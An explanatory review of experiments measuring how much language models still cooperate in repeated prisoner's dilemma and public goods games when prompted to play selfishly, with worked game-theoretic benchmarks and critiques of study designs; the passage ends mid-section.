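# How much language models cooperate when told to play selfishly in repeated games

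## The games, the instructions and what models do without them

Companies increasingly use large language models as agents that buy and negotiate on someone's behalf. Researchers study how these agents treat one another by having them play simple games from economics, mainly the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In both, a player can cooperate, giving up some of its own payoff to help others, or keep what it has. Some models cooperate a great deal when nobody has told them how to behave. Experimenters have therefore told models to be selfish, competitive or aggressive, and counted how often they still cooperate. Cooperation that continues despite such an instruction is residual cooperation.

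The first question is how fully a selfish instruction overrides a model's cooperative habits. The second is how much this varies between model families, meaning models from different developers. The third is whether models follow selfish instructions less faithfully than cooperative ones. Answering it requires testing both kinds of instruction, because a model that responds weakly to all instructions has a different fault from one that responds weakly only to selfish ones.

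The answers matter to people who deploy an agent to act for one side. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, points to agents that already negotiate contracts and procure supplies for a principal, whose returns depend on how readily the agent gives way. The answers also matter to social scientists who use models as stand-ins for human subjects. If a model told to play a selfish person keeps sharing, the simulated population will be too generous. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) addresses a version of this problem by conditioning models on social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much weight a person gives to other people's payoffs. Games are also convenient for people who test whether models follow instructions, because obedience can be measured numerically.

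### The prisoner's dilemma

The game is named after a story. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of something minor. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

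Stripped of the story, the game has two moves, cooperate and defect, and four payoffs. Two cooperators each receive the reward R. Two defectors each receive the punishment P. When one defects on a cooperator, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, used the most familiar numbers, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 (the first figure in each cell is player A's):

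| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting scores more whatever B does, so a player who cares only about points has no reason to cooperate in a single round. Game theorists call such a move strictly dominant. Accounts of the repeated game usually add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout. In this game, 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so the condition holds.

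Other experimenters used payoffs with the same ordering but different gaps between them. People, at least, cooperate less when R is far below T, as Fontana and colleagues note from earlier human experiments. A cooperation rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to behaviour under another study's payoffs.

### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each of n players receives an endowment E and decides how much of it, c, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m and divides it equally among all players, including those who put nothing in. Player i ends the round with

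πᵢ = E − cᵢ + (m/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

A player who puts one point into the pot gets m/n of a point back. When m is smaller than n, that return is less than one point, so a selfish player contributes nothing. The group as a whole gains from every point contributed as long as m is larger than 1, so the game is a dilemma only when m is between 1 and n.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a simple version in which four players each started with 100 points and contributed all or none of them. The pot was doubled and split equally, so each contributed point returned half a point to every player. If all four contribute, each ends with 200, and if nobody does, each keeps 100. A lone free-rider ends with 250, and a lone contributor ends with 50.

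### Repetition, strategies and the cooperation rate

When a player meets the same partner repeatedly, a move in one round can affect how the partner behaves in later rounds. How much this matters depends on the number of rounds, called the horizon, and on whether the players know it. If they know that round ten is the last, defection in round ten carries no later penalty. Two players who both expect defection in round ten have no future cooperation to protect in round nine, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. This argument requires a known last round, which experimenters often remove by letting chance decide after each round whether to continue. With a continuation probability of 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average. When exactly a selfish player should cooperate depends on the partner as well as the horizon.

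A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that chooses each move based on the history of play. The strategies "always cooperate" and "always defect" ignore the history. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Some studies use a variant called suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round.

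With the payoffs above, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each over ten rounds. A player that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14, while its partner earns 9. Against a partner that always cooperates, it earns 50 and the partner earns nothing. Always defecting therefore beats a tit-for-tat partner, but earns less than half of the 30 points that cooperating would have earned. So an instruction to beat the other player can call for different play than an instruction to earn as much as possible.

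The cooperation rate is the share of a player's moves that are cooperative. Fontana and colleagues calculated the fraction of repeated games in which the model cooperated in each round, then averaged those fractions over all rounds. The rate is easy to misread because it depends on the partner as well as the player. Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player cooperates 100% of the time with a partner that always cooperates, but only 10% of the time with one that always defects.

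In a public goods game, the cooperation rate is the share of the endowment contributed, but published rates don't always match this definition. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports baseline cooperation rates of 100% for Claude and 96% for Gemini in a contribution game with 20 tokens per player. However, Claude contributed 10 tokens on average and Gemini 12. Those are 50% and 60% of the endowment, which reverses the order of the two models.

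### System prompts, personas and training

A language model has no memory of earlier rounds unless its input includes them. For each move, a surrounding program assembles a text containing the rules, the history of play and the question of what to do next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. Much of the text is sent as an ordinary user message. Most chat models also accept a system prompt, which the operator places before the conversation and which the model is meant to treat as standing instructions.

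A persona is a description of a character or attitude for the model to adopt, such as a selfish trader or a generous neighbour, and it can appear in either place. A selfish instruction may be a persona or simply a statement that the model should care about its own payoff.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which is called pretraining. They then train it on example conversations and on judgements of its answers, to make it helpful and considerate to its users. Li and Shirado suggest that this second stage favours cooperative behaviour, even when the pretraining text contained every kind of response to a social dilemma. They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it. If they are right, an instruction to play selfishly goes against tendencies that the second stage strengthened.

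Measuring the effect of an instruction requires a default rate, which is how often the same model cooperates in the same game with no instruction about how selfish to be. This rate is hard to obtain, but Li and Shirado came close. Their system prompt told the model only that it was taking part in a study and should read the instructions and answer the question, and their game text named no goal. Fontana and colleagues also set out to measure baseline behaviour and deliberately avoided personas, but their system prompt told the model that a player's objective was "to get the highest possible number of points in the long run". Read strictly, that is a mild selfish instruction, and many studies of supposedly uninstructed play contain a similar sentence.

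### What the first experiments found

Fontana and colleagues had three models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random, each with a fixed probability from 0 to 1. They repeated each game 100 times. As a check, they quizzed the models on the rules, the history and the running totals, and the models answered most questions with 80% to 100% accuracy. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with opponents that did so in 40% of rounds or fewer, but above that level it switched quite abruptly to cooperating most of the time. GPT-3.5 cooperated in roughly 20% to 40% of rounds even against opponents that mostly defected. Llama 3 stayed below 30% against every opponent except one that always cooperated.

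The paper concludes that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and that Llama 3 was closer to them. This comparison is rough because the human data come from earlier experiments with other designs. Cooperating with a random opponent more clearly went against the objective in the models' prompt. Such an opponent does not react to what the model does, so cooperating gives up points every time and gains nothing later.

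*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reported less generous play. The possible payoffs in its prisoner's dilemma were 10, 8, 5 and 0, and the models were told that the game would last ten rounds. GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperated. When a partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection.

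This held when the researchers reordered the options, relabelled them, changed the cover story or lengthened the game. Across the variations in labels and units, joint cooperation stayed at or below 10%, except in two versions that paid in coins. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds even when told in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, so it had not simply missed the pattern. Telling the model that other players sometimes make mistakes did bring cooperation back.

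Unforgiving play also earned more points here. Against a partner that cooperates unconditionally from round two onwards, nine defections earn 90 points and nine cooperative moves earn 72. A low cooperation rate can therefore come from resentment-like retaliation or from an attempt to maximize points, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

### Why a cooperative default cannot be assumed

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and the tendency to cooperate has since become much less uniform. Part of the change came with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Li and Shirado ran a single-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times per model under their neutral prompt. GPT-4o cooperated 95 times, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so only 16 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times, but only 3 times in its reasoning version. Claude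 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 100 times without extended thinking and 96 times with it, while DeepSeek's V3 cooperated only 3 times even without explicit reasoning.

Two models can differ in more than how much they reason, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within one model. In the public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when the prompt made it write out fifteen steps first. This is better evidence than a comparison between models that reasoning itself lowers cooperation, at least for GPT-4o.

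By 2026, defection in single-round dilemmas had become common, with or without reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this for every recent model it tested. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), eight of nine models defected essentially every time, and GPT-4o was the exception. In both studies the prompt told the model to maximise its own points, so the results describe play under a light selfish instruction. For these models, that one sentence was enough to remove almost all cooperation in a single round.

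Other recent studies found the opposite. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that two Llama models cooperated in nearly every round of a prisoner's dilemma when they answered without reasoning. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), most of the models tested cooperated more than people did, both when partners stayed the same and when they changed. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with the same partner and in 28.5% with changing partners. Affonso's default cooperation rates for 25 models range from 1.5% to 71.5%.

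Knowing a model's family is not enough to predict how much it cooperates by default. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of that comparison with people, and a Qwen model contributed nothing at baseline in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. The games and prompts differed, so both figures could be right. But an experimenter who finds a Qwen model cooperating 10% of the time under a selfish instruction could interpret that as near-complete obedience or none at all, depending on which default applies. The default has to be measured with the same model version, game and wording, apart from the instruction.

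## Working out what a fully selfish player would do

An experimenter can measure how far a selfish instruction moved a model by comparing its cooperation rate with its default rate. To judge whether the model obeyed, the experimenter also needs the cooperation rate of a player that follows the instruction perfectly. That rate is zero in a single round, but it is often higher in a repeated game, because a player that cares only about its own earnings may cooperate for several rounds to keep a useful partner cooperating.

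### Three goals behind one word

A prompt to play selfishly can mean at least three things: earn as much as possible for yourself, finish as far ahead of the other player as possible, or defect in every round. A cooperation rate of zero is correct against every partner only if the prompt means to defect in every round.

In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) tested selfish and competitive personas in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 0 dollars. If the other player cooperates, a player who defects finishes the round 7 dollars ahead, and one who cooperates finishes level. If the other player defects, a player who defects finishes level, and one who cooperates finishes 7 dollars behind. Defecting therefore raises a player's payoff relative to the other's by T − S, or 7 dollars, whatever the other player does in that round.

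The gain to the player's own total is much smaller. Defection adds 2 dollars against a partner that cooperates and 3 against one that defects. If the partner responds by defecting for good, the player earns 2 dollars less in every later round, since mutual defection pays 3 and mutual cooperation pays 5. So a player that wants the highest total has to weigh the immediate gain against these later losses.

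Retaliation also limits the lead. A player's lead over a whole game is 7 dollars for each round in which it defected, minus 7 dollars for each round in which its partner did. Tit-for-tat defects one round after its partner does, which cancels the lead from every defection except one in the last round. No player can therefore finish more than 7 dollars ahead of tit-for-tat. A player can get that lead by always defecting or by defecting only in the last round. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) proves a general version for a class of symmetric two-player games that includes standard public goods games and all games with two moves. In these games, no opponent can lead tit-for-tat by more than the largest gap possible in one round.

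Against some partners, constant defection is a poor way even to build a lead. One of the thirteen scripted partners in Affonso's experiments, called soft majority, cooperates if the other player has cooperated more than half the time. If it opens with cooperation and the game lasts six rounds, a player who always defects finishes 7 dollars ahead of it, while a player who cooperates three times and then defects three times finishes 21 dollars ahead.

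Models respond differently when told to exploit the other player than when told to maximize their own points. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model for its opening move and for its move after every possible outcome of the previous round. They then repeated the questions with one extra sentence in the prompt. With "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models defected throughout, except that GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 did not always defect in the opening move. With "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defected almost always, but Llama played grim trigger. GPT-5 played a variable form of win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

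If the partner reciprocates, Llama followed the instruction to play selfishly better than Claude did, although it looks less obedient on a count of cooperative moves. With the payoffs in that experiment (5, 3, 1 and 0), grim trigger soon earns far more against tit-for-tat than constant defection does.

### When the players know the last round

Backward induction is the argument that selfish players who will defect in a known last round will also defect in the round before it, and so on back to the first. In a six-round game with the dollar payoffs above, two selfish players who follow this argument earn 18 dollars each, when they could have earned 30 each by cooperating throughout. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, constant defection by both is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of plans in which each is a best reply to the other from every possible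 point in the game, including points that are never reached. The players don't need to know the exact number of rounds, because a shared upper limit is enough to start the argument.

The case for defecting in the last round is much stronger than the case for defecting in the first. Pal and colleagues point out that defecting in a known last round is best whatever a player believes about its partner. The argument for defecting in earlier rounds depends on each player being certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. The encyclopedia adds the even less realistic requirement that players keep this belief after seeing evidence against it. After four rounds of mutual cooperation, a player would still have to expect defection in the fifth.

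A selfish player can gain by cooperating even if it thinks its partner will probably always defect. Suppose it thinks the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. The player could cooperate in round one, then defect in every later round if the partner defected, or cooperate until the last round and defect there if the partner cooperated. This plan earns 32q + 15(1 − q) dollars on average, while constant defection earns 22q + 18(1 − q). The plan earns more when q exceeds 3/13, or about 23%. In a game of n rounds the threshold is 3/(2n + 1), which is about 1.5% for a hundred rounds.

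People seem to behave as if they have such doubts. According to the encyclopedia, they play long games of fixed length in much the same way as games of indeterminate length, except in the final few rounds.

The five models in the study by Pal and colleagues were more cooperative still. When the prompt specified exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected only in the last round of every game, and the other four models cooperated even then. The prompts did not tell the models to play selfishly, so they were not disobeying an instruction. But a model told to maximise its own points clearly fails to do so if it cooperates in a known last round, because defecting would earn more points whatever it believes about its partner.

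### When the end is uncertain

Now suppose that the game continues after each round with probability δ, and that the partner plays grim trigger. A player that always cooperates earns R in every round that takes place, so its expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player that defects immediately earns T once. From then on the partner defects, so the best it can do is earn P in each later round, for an expected total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

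R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 7, R = 5 and P = 3, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A game with that continuation probability lasts only two rounds on average, so cooperating can be in a selfish player's interest even when the game is likely to be short. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 give the same threshold, and those in Akata and colleagues' game (10, 8, 5 and 0) give 0.4.

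Tit-for-tat has a further condition because it returns to cooperation after the other player does. A player can therefore alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns T and S in turn. Steady cooperation earns at least as much as this only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S). This is 0.4 for the dollar payoffs, so the threshold there stays at 0.5. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is two thirds, so a selfish player needs a longer expected game to cooperate steadily with tit-for-tat than with grim trigger.

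Without this calculation, a model that ignores the horizon can look as if it isn't reasoning. Pal and colleagues told their models that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Llama played grim trigger in every case. Grim trigger was a best reply to itself even at 50%, where the continuation probability was exactly at the threshold for their payoffs. Claude also kept one strategy throughout, cooperating unless it had just been exploited. That is harder to defend, because the strategy is a best reply to itself only if the game has no chance of ending.

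Meeting the threshold makes cooperation sensible against a particular kind of partner, but a selfish player doesn't always have to cooperate, because constant defection is always a best reply to constant defection. The encyclopedia cites a "folk theorem" that, when the future matters enough, any frequency of mutual cooperation, from never to always, can occur in some Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other). There is therefore no single selfish benchmark for an open-ended game between two models whose strategies nobody has measured.

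Experiments with people show that the condition predicts cooperation only loosely. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects and estimated how often people would open with cooperation under the payoffs of an early experiment, for which the threshold is a continuation probability of one third. At a probability of 0.5, well above the threshold, the estimate for subjects playing their fifteenth game was only about 50%, compared with 81% at 0.895. They conclude that high cooperation rates emerge only when cooperating is a safe choice even for someone unsure what the partner will do.

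### Six rounds against four partners

Scripted partners make it much easier to work out what a fully selfish player would do, because the experimenter knows exactly how each partner will respond. Phelps and Russell used four strategies for the partners: tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat that opens with defection, always cooperating and always defecting. They set the game at six rounds and stated this in the prompt. The table gives the most a player can earn against each partner, in dollars.

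| Partner | Best reply | Best reply earns | Constant defection earns | Cooperative moves in best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate five times, then defect | 32 | 22 | 5 of 6 |
| Tit-for-tat opening with defection | Cooperate five times, then defect | 27 | 18 | 5 of 6 |
| Always cooperates | Defect six times | 42 | 42 | 0 of 6 |
| Always defects | Defect six times | 18 | 18 | 0 of 6 |

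Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates for five rounds and defects in the sixth earns 25 dollars and then 7, for a total of 32. Defecting in both of the last two rounds earns 7 dollars in round five but only 3 in round six, which lowers the total to 30. Constant defection earns 7 dollars in the first round and 3 in each of the other five, for a total of 22.

When tit-for-tat opens with defection, the player earns nothing by cooperating in round one. But that move leads the partner to cooperate in round two, and the remaining rounds bring in four payments of 5 dollars and one of 7. Cooperating has no such benefit with partners that never react. Cooperating throughout with the unconditional cooperator would earn 30 dollars instead of 42, and doing so with the unconditional defector would earn nothing.

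A selfish player that knew each partner's rule would cooperate in 10 of 24 moves across the four partners, or about 42%. A model with a residual cooperation rate of 42% in this design could therefore be following a selfish instruction perfectly.

Real players have to discover their partner's rule by playing. If a selfish player knows only that it faces one of these four partners, each equally likely, it can average at most 26.50 dollars a game, compared with 29.75 if it knew the rule and 25 if it always defected. Several plans reach this maximum. One opens with cooperation and, if the partner also cooperated, defects in round two to see whether the partner retaliates. The cooperation rates of these plans range from 29% to 54%, so 42% is better read as the middle of a range than as an exact target. Always defecting is also a smaller mistake for a player that doesn't know the rule, because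 it costs 1.50 dollars a game on average instead of 4.75.

Phelps and Russell similarly conjectured that selfish players would sometimes cooperate to draw the partner in and exploit it later. But they tested the hypothesis that selfish players would cooperate minimally with every partner. In their prompt, the object was "to earn as much money as possible", and the conjecture better describes how a player with that goal would behave.

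Each design needs its own benchmark. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), models played ten rounds each against tit-for-tat, a random player, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, scoring 5, 3, 1 or 0 points per round. Cooperating raises later payoffs only against tit-for-tat. A selfish player that knew the partners and the number of rounds would cooperate nine times with tit-for-tat and never with the others, or in 22.5% of all moves. A cooperation rate of 40% would be close to the selfish benchmark in the six-round design and nearly double it in this one.

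### The same calculation for public goods

A selfish player can give up little by cooperating, as in the two-player public goods game that Long and Teplica (2025) gave to language models in *The AI in the Mirror*. Each player receives 10 points a round and chooses how many to put in a pot, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before the two players split it equally. Each point contributed returns 0.8 to its contributor, a net loss of 0.2. If both players contribute everything, each earns 16 points a round, compared with 10 if neither contributes.

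One possible partner contributes all 10 points in the first round and then copies the other player's previous contribution. Each point a player contributes with this partner loses them 0.2 points now and gains them 0.8 in the next round. Over 20 rounds, the number Long and Teplica announced, the best reply is to contribute everything for 19 rounds and nothing in the last. This earns 322 points, while contributing nothing throughout earns 208. The fully selfish cooperation rate is therefore 95% against this partner, but zero against one that contributes the same amount whatever happens.

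Each contributed point lowers the contributor's score by 0.2 and raises the other player's by 0.8, so it reduces the contributor's lead by a full point. A model told to beat the other player therefore has a much stronger reason to withhold points than one told to maximise its own score.

If the game has no fixed end and the partner plays grim trigger, the continuation condition applies here too. If contributing everything counts as cooperation and contributing nothing counts as defection, T is 18, R is 16 and P is 10, so the threshold is 2/8, or 0.25. A selfish player therefore does better by cooperating in this game under a shorter expected horizon than in the prisoner's dilemmas above.

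### Counting only the excess

Excess cooperation is the part of residual cooperation that a player pursuing the instructed goal would not have chosen, and only that part is evidence that the instruction failed to override a cooperative habit. An experimenter can measure it as follows:

1. Name the goal. Read the whole prompt for it, because a persona may call for beating rivals while the rules ask for the highest total.
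2. Compute the best reply to each partner, starting from the last round and working backwards. If several replies tie, or if the player could not have known the partner's rule, use a range.
3. Subtract the best reply's cooperation rate from the observed rate for each partner separately, and count only the positive differences as excess.

Averaging cooperation rates over partners before subtracting the benchmark can hide most of the excess cooperation. For example, a model told to earn as much as possible might cooperate half the time with each of the four six-round partners. Its overall rate of 50% is 8 percentage points above the benchmark of 42%. But it cooperates 50 points too often with each of the two unconditional partners and 33 points too seldom with each of the two that reciprocate. If shortfalls count as zero, its average excess is 25 points. The shortfall also reduces the model's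 earnings, but it can't be a sign of generosity.

Even the cooperation rate against a single partner can mislead. A player that defects in round one against tit-for-tat and then cooperates five times has the same rate as an ideal selfish player, five in six, but earns 27 dollars instead of 32. Where the records allow it, researchers should therefore compare each move with the best move available given the history so far. By that standard, the opening defection was a mistake, the next four moves were sound, and the player should have defected in round six.

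## Choosing the words of the instruction

A prompt can convey the goal by describing a selfish character, using the bare adjective "selfish", or stating what the player should maximise. The names of the moves can also raise or lower cooperation. In some experiments, seemingly cosmetic changes affected cooperation more than switching from a neutral role to a selfish one.

### Fifteen roles and four partners

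Phelps and Russell ran the first large test of selfish wording, using three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in March, June and November 2023. The models are obsolete, but the experiment is a good guide to what can go wrong when researchers put a word like "selfish" in a model's instructions and measure how often it cooperates.

Each game began with one of 15 roles, three in each of five groups: altruistic, cooperative, control, selfish and competitive. One selfish role was "a shrewd businessperson who excels at identifying opportunities for personal profit". One competitive role was "a fiercely competitive athlete, driven by the desire to win at any cost". The three controls were a participant in a psychology experiment, a helpful assistant, and no role.

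The researchers paired each role with 30 random ways of presenting the game, which made 450 simulated participants. The presentations varied the labels of the two moves, which label meant cooperation, which move came first, the use of capitals, the partner's pronoun, and whether the model had to explain its choices. None of these variations changed the payoffs. Each participant played each of the four scripted partners three times under every combination of three model versions and two output randomness settings, for a total of 32,400 six-round games of the prisoner's dilemma.

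The same participants also played the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to a partner who has no say. The table shows mean results for both games. The missing shares follow from the published counts and the planned totals of 6,480 dilemma games and 1,620 dictator games per group.

| Group | Cooperation rate, dilemma | Dilemma games missing | Share given, dictator game | Dictator games missing |
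|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 7.2% | 44% | 1.0% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 4.4% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Control | 56% | 14.8% | 18% | 9.3% |
| Selfish | 41% | 9.9% | 5% | 2.1% |
| Competitive | 34% | 13.9% | 3% | 1.8% |

GPT-3.5 followed the selfish and competitive roles almost perfectly in the dictator game, where it only had to keep the money. Its 41% cooperation rate in the dilemma is therefore probably not due to a failure to understand the role. Two differences between the games could each have raised cooperation in the dilemma. A selfish player can have good reasons to cooperate with a partner that reciprocates, and the dilemma is much harder to play well.

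Cooperation also varied very widely around the averages. The median selfish game had two cooperative moves out of six, and the middle half of the games covered a range of five moves. Some of this variation came from the presentation and the choice of role within a group. In the fitted statistical model, a one-standard-deviation difference between participants in the same group changed the odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) by a factor of about 2.7. Replacing a control role with a selfish one changed the odds by a factor of about 2 for the June version facing an unconditional defector.

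### Why the match with the selfish benchmark is accidental

The selfish group cooperated in 41% of moves, close to the 42% expected in this design from a selfish player who knew each partner's rule. However, the results by partner show that the group followed the instruction less closely than these similar totals suggest. Phelps and Russell plot these results and publish odds ratios from which the selfish group's rates can be roughly calculated. The calculated rates describe a typical participant, so they average slightly less than 41%.

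| Partner | March version | June version | November version | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 32% | 23% | 33% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat opening with defection | 35% | 26% | 34% | 83% |
| Tit-for-tat | 57% | 46% | 42% | 83% |
| Always cooperates | 54% | 35% | 43% | 0% |

The selfish group cooperated too much with the two partners that never react and too little with the two that reciprocate. These errors happen to cancel out in the average.

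In all three versions, the selfish group cooperated with unconditional defectors and with tit-for-tat partners that opened with defection at statistically indistinguishable rates. A player that cooperated to test its partner's rule would stop cooperating with the unconditional defector and continue with the tit-for-tat partner. Whatever its cause, the cooperation did little to help the model find a useful partner.

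The pattern was even clearer in the first version of the study. In *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics*, Phelps and Russell (2023) ran 1,800 games on a single GPT-3.5 model, with roles that GPT-4 had written. The selfish roles cooperated in only 15% of moves and the altruistic ones in 90%, which looks like a strong response to the instruction. The selfish rate was 0% with both partners that opened with cooperation and about 30% with both that opened with defection. The model therefore gave up the gains from cooperating with tit-for-tat and lost money by cooperating with a partner that always defected.

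The versions of GPT-3.5 in the larger study also differed from one another. The March and June versions cooperated more with partners that opened with cooperation. The November version's cooperation varied so little between partners that no difference passed Phelps and Russell's strict significance threshold. They regarded this as closer to their hypothesis of minimal cooperation with every partner (H7), though they list H7 as unsupported overall. The November version was closer to H7 only in treating its partners similarly, since it still cooperated in at least a third of its moves. A player that barely distinguishes between these partners also can't be earning as much as possible.

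Hypothesis H10, that competitive players would cooperate little with any partner but more than selfish players did, was partly right. Competitive players cooperated about equally little with every partner in the March and November versions, but they cooperated less than selfish players in all three versions. This order makes sense, because a player who only wants to finish ahead never gains by cooperating with any of these four partners. Even so, competitive players cooperated in roughly 21% to 37% of their moves with the two unconditional partners.

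### Two goals in one prompt

Phelps and Russell also told all five groups, including the altruists, that the object was to earn as much money as possible. They kept this sentence constant so that only the role would differ between groups, and they told the model to make decisions consistent with its role. Using the same sentence makes the groups easier to compare, but it makes each group's cooperation rate harder to interpret.

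The difficulty is clearest when the altruistic group plays a partner that always defects, because the role requires cooperating in every round while the money goal favors never cooperating. By the same rough calculation, the altruistic group cooperated with that partner about half the time in the March and June versions, and about 82% of the time in the November version. A compromise between the two instructions would produce this kind of partial cooperation, but the experiment cannot show that the money sentence caused it.

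The control group's 56% is also not a true default rate, because those participants had a mild selfish instruction. Phelps and Russell suggest that conditional reciprocity may be GPT's default behaviour, because the control group played much like the cooperative group. But reciprocity can help a player earn money, so the control group may have been trying to follow its instruction.

"Neutral" roles that give the model no goal can still produce very different play. In the 2023 version, Phelps and Russell found that a model given the role of a participant in a psychology experiment cooperated with an unconditional cooperator in 93% of moves. With the other two control prompts, it cooperated in 44% and 43%. The choice of control prompt can therefore more than double the apparent default rate of cooperation.

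Some of the roles also mix goals. In the competitive group, only the athlete cares solely about winning. The "ruthless equities trader" prioritises personal gain, and the ambitious entrepreneur wants both to advance their own interests and to outperform rivals. In the selfish group, the politician seeks power and influence, which the game doesn't offer. The difference between the group averages, 41% and 34%, therefore probably understates how differently a model would play with a purely selfish goal than with a purely competitive one.

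### Refusals and invalid answers

When a model refused to play or gave an invalid choice, Phelps and Russell left the game out of the analysis. This removed 3,254 dilemma games, or 10% of the total. The share removed ranged from 4.4% in the cooperative group to 14.8% in the control group.

A model that refuses to act as a ruthless trader fails to follow the instruction, just as one that cooperates does, so leaving out its games overstates how well it followed the instruction. Counting every missing game first as full defection and then as full cooperation gives the possible range of each group's cooperation rate: 29% to 43% for the competitive group, 37% to 47% for the selfish group, and 48% to 63% for the control group. The competitive and selfish ranges overlap, so the missing games could in principle have reversed the order of those two groups. In the worst case, the selfish and control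 groups would be only about one percentage point apart.

These are extreme assumptions, and most of the missing answers were probably not moral objections. The control group had the most missing games, even though its roles gave the model nothing to object to. In the 2023 version, all 15 missing games came from the role of a participant in a psychology experiment, and none from a selfish or competitive role.

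The length of the game may explain much of the rest. If one bad answer spoils a whole game, an error rate of about 1.7% per move would spoil 9.9% of six-round games. The selfish group lost 2.1% of its dictator games to bad answers, and those games required only one answer each. The selfish role therefore seems to have caused bad answers at about the same rate per decision in both games.

Counting invalid answers as defection can hide a model's refusal to play selfishly. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a program asked once more after an unreadable reply and recorded a defection if the second reply was also unreadable. A model that kept answering a selfish prompt with a lecture on fairness would therefore appear to have obeyed it. Researchers should count refusals and formatting errors separately, because only refusals are evidence that the model resisted the instruction.

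### Adjectives and backstories

A shorter instruction avoids some of the extra goals that come with a role. In late 2023 and early 2024, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard to play a trust game as selfish or unselfish individuals (*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, 2025). In this game, a sender passes some of its 12 points to a receiver, the experimenter triples them, and the receiver decides how much to return. In a single round, a purely selfish receiver returns nothing, so a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing.

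The adjective had a large effect, and it mattered more than which model was playing or whether the game was repeated. Under the selfish instruction, all three models sent and returned less than people did, but still more than zero.

This is some evidence of residual generosity, but the method makes it hard to interpret. Each model played both sides of the game, so the sender had no independent partner. A single request covered 30 one-shot games, so the model may have been composing a plausible set of results instead of making 30 separate decisions. The word "selfish" also doesn't specify how selfish the player should be. Someone who returns a little less than average could fairly be called selfish, so a small positive return doesn't necessarily violate the instruction.

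Backstories describe a person in more detail but often leave the goal less explicit. For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 characters in European Portuguese and gave them to four small open models. One character was a charming car salesman who is always thinking of his own profit. Each character played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4.1 mini, with moves called Split and Steal. The two players exchanged a few sentences before each decision.

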